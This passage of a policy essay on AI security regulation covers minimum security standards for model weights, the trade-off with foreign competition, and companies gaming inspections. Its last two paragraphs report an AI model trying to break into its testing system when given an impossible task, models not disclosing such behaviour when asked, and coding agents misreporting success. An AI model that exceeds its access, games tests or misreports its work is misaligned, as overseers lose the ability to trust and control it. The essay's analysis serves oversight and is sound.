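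A minimum safety level for both companies works better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies would not reach these levels on their own, because each would rather leave the work to the other. The rule lets each rely on the other to do its share.

The security law should therefore bind the developer as well as any cloud company that stores the weights. A rule for the cloud company alone could lead the developer to neglect security among its own staff and in its own software. But the model is a poor guide to how companies would feel about the law, since customers may pay nothing extra for secure weights. It also assumes perfect enforcement and a developer without competitors. It suggests only that a low minimum for one company can let another do less, not that every modest rule backfires.

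### Foreign competitors, missing knowledge and gamed tests

The most common objection is that a strict rule would help foreign competitors. The American exhaust limits also applied to imported cars, so Honda and Volvo had to meet them. An AI law could likewise cover any company that sells in the country, but not a foreign government that trains a model for its own use.

This objection is weaker for security than for a general pause, because theft is one way in which such a government could catch up. Suppose the standard delays a developer by k months and lowers the chance of theft by q, and a theft would cost the developer its whole lead of L months. The standard protects the lead if

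q × L > k.

If the lead is nine months and the rule cuts the chance of theft from 40% to 10%, the rule is worth a delay of up to 2.7 months. The real delay could be longer. Thiergart and colleagues admit that their limits on moving data, designed for Level 5, might make it infeasible to train one model across distant data centres. The rule also has to cover every company near the frontier, since a thief can choose the least protected one.

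Regulators will also know less than the companies they regulate. Security companies and chipmakers could give evidence about AI, as catalyst suppliers did about cars. The task force behind the Level 5 draft already includes about 100 technical specialists, some of them security engineers from frontier developers. Their knowledge is valuable, but a regulator should not let developers alone decide what is feasible.

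Ball and Ramakrishnan think early regulation should mainly improve what the public and the government know about the risks. That is a good reason to start audits before the deadline. It is a weaker reason to postpone all firm requirements, because companies need years to build secure facilities.

Finally, a company may prepare for the inspection and neglect everything else, as truck engine makers did in the 1990s. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason, but it also sells private tests to developers, so a regulator would want more than one tester. For security obligations, unannounced test attacks and reports of actual break-ins would make cheating harder.

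With AI, the model itself may also exploit the test. AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to break into the testing system, and set off a security alert. When AISI asked models about such behaviour, their answers did not reliably disclose it. The first version of the Level 5 draft contains no measures aimed specifically at a model that works against its own developer, so a company could satisfy every control in it while its model posed an insider threat that inspectors had not looked for.

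Checking models in real use would help, as it did with diesel engines. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found serious misreporting of success in about 2% of 8,600 working sessions with coding agents. A regulator could require developers to keep records of such sessions for models above the threshold and let auditors choose which records to read.
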